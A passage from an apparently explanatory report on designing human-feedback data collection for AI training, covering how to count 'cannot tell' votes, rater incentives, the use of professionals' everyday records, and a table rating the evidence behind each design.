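A rater who has no preference, or lacks the knowledge to form one, may fall back on a reviewer's known taste. Letting raters answer "cannot tell" without a penalty removes the need to choose, provided the collector doesn't count that answer as a disagreement. In its 2020 agreement figures, OpenAI left out every comparison in which the rater or researcher expressed indifference. It didn't test whether doing so made raters more honest.

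Collectors also have to decide how to count "can't tell" votes. Suppose that, out of 100 raters, 44 choose A, 16 choose B and 40 say they can't tell. If the collector drops the 40, A wins 73% of the remaining votes and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.0. If the collector splits them evenly between A and B, A wins 64% and the gap is about 0.57. Dropping them makes sense if those raters lacked the time or knowledge to judge, while splitting them makes sense if they thought A and B were equally good. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot tell" would let the collector distinguish these cases.

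Uncertain answers can still be useful. OpenAI's raters recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale. Their less confident choices helped the reward model less, but including them was better than leaving them out. A collector who invites raters to skip every close comparison may therefore lose information.

An answer that nobody can mark wrong also appeals to people who want to finish quickly. At $10 a comparison, a lawyer who pressed "cannot tell" once a minute would earn $600 an hour. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem with scores from 1 to 10. If many scores clustered around values such as 7 and 8, raters could pass the quality checks using simple strategies. They suggest asking raters to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction instead. Two raters who disagree about the worst problem may still each accept that the other has found a real one.

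### Recording ordinary work

A collector could use work that professionals produce anyway, such as letters the employment lawyer has already sent to clients, instead of asking for demonstrations that an assessor will judge. The hand-washing studies suggest that these two kinds of work can differ greatly.

But ordinary work has its own incentives. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer made this argument about medical records in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). A stroke diagnosis enters the records only if the patient seeks care, a doctor investigates and someone writes down the result, often for billing. When they trained a model to predict strokes among emergency patients, its strongest predictors included accidental injuries and screening for colon cancer. Neither has an obvious connection with strokes, but both are common among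 people who use a lot of healthcare, so the model had partly learned to predict who gets diagnosed rather than who gets ill.

Records of doctors' decisions raise the same problem more directly. If doctors order extra tests because the tests are profitable or protect them from lawsuits, a model that imitates them will do the same. The lawyer's letters may be long because the firm bills by the hour, and cautious because a client might sue. They also omit anything the lawyer chose to say by phone instead.

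Collecting both staged answers and letters from the lawyer's daily work could help, because the incentives differ. If useless citations appear in the staged answers but not in the letters, the lawyer probably added them for the reviewer. If elaborate disclaimers appear only in the letters, the more likely cause is the firm's fear of being sued. This comparison works best with letters the lawyer wrote before knowing anyone would collect them, since people who know their daily work will train a model may start performing in that work too.

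### Designs matched to second goals

The table covers the designs in this section together with the checks and payment rules described earlier. The last column rates the evidence that a design makes contributors' answers more honest or accurate.

| Second goal | Designs | Main tests | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing quickly | Hourly pay, golden questions, repeated questions, quality bonuses | Randomised pay experiments in crowd work; a 90-person trial of golden questions | Moderate for crowd work, weak for AI data |
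| Letting a chatbot do the work | Peer prediction that compares raters only where the chatbot gave the same answer | Real ratings mixed with simulated cheats | Weak |
| Pleasing a reviewer | Hiding the reviewer's views, separate appraisal, Bayesian truth serum | Psychology experiments with mixed results; a survey of psychologists | Moderate elsewhere, untested for AI data |
| Deferring to senior colleagues | Hiding names from fellow reviewers | Randomised trial by Rastogi and colleagues | Moderate for less deference, none for better decisions |
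| Sparing someone or avoiding retaliation | Private ratings, simultaneous reviews | Labour market data from Filippas and colleagues; Airbnb's randomised experiment | Strong for franker ratings, weak for accuracy |
| Avoiding the trouble a low rating causes | Boomerang | Two experiments by Gaikwad and colleagues with 77 people in total | Weak to moderate |
| Winning a prize or impressing peers | Bonuses for questions that other experts answer the same way | Used for GPQA, without a controlled comparison | Weak |
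| Hedging or hiding uncertainty | Scoring rules, "cannot tell" answers | Laboratory experiments on scoring rules | Mixed for scoring rules, none for "cannot tell" |
| Steering the model | Medians, charges for influence, more weight for accurate raters | Proofs and simulations | Theoretical only |
| Spoiling the model | Limits on each person's share of the labels | Calculations | Theoretical only |
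| Looking good in a demonstration | Records of ordinary work | Hospital studies with and without observers | Moderate that observation changes behaviour, none for trained models |
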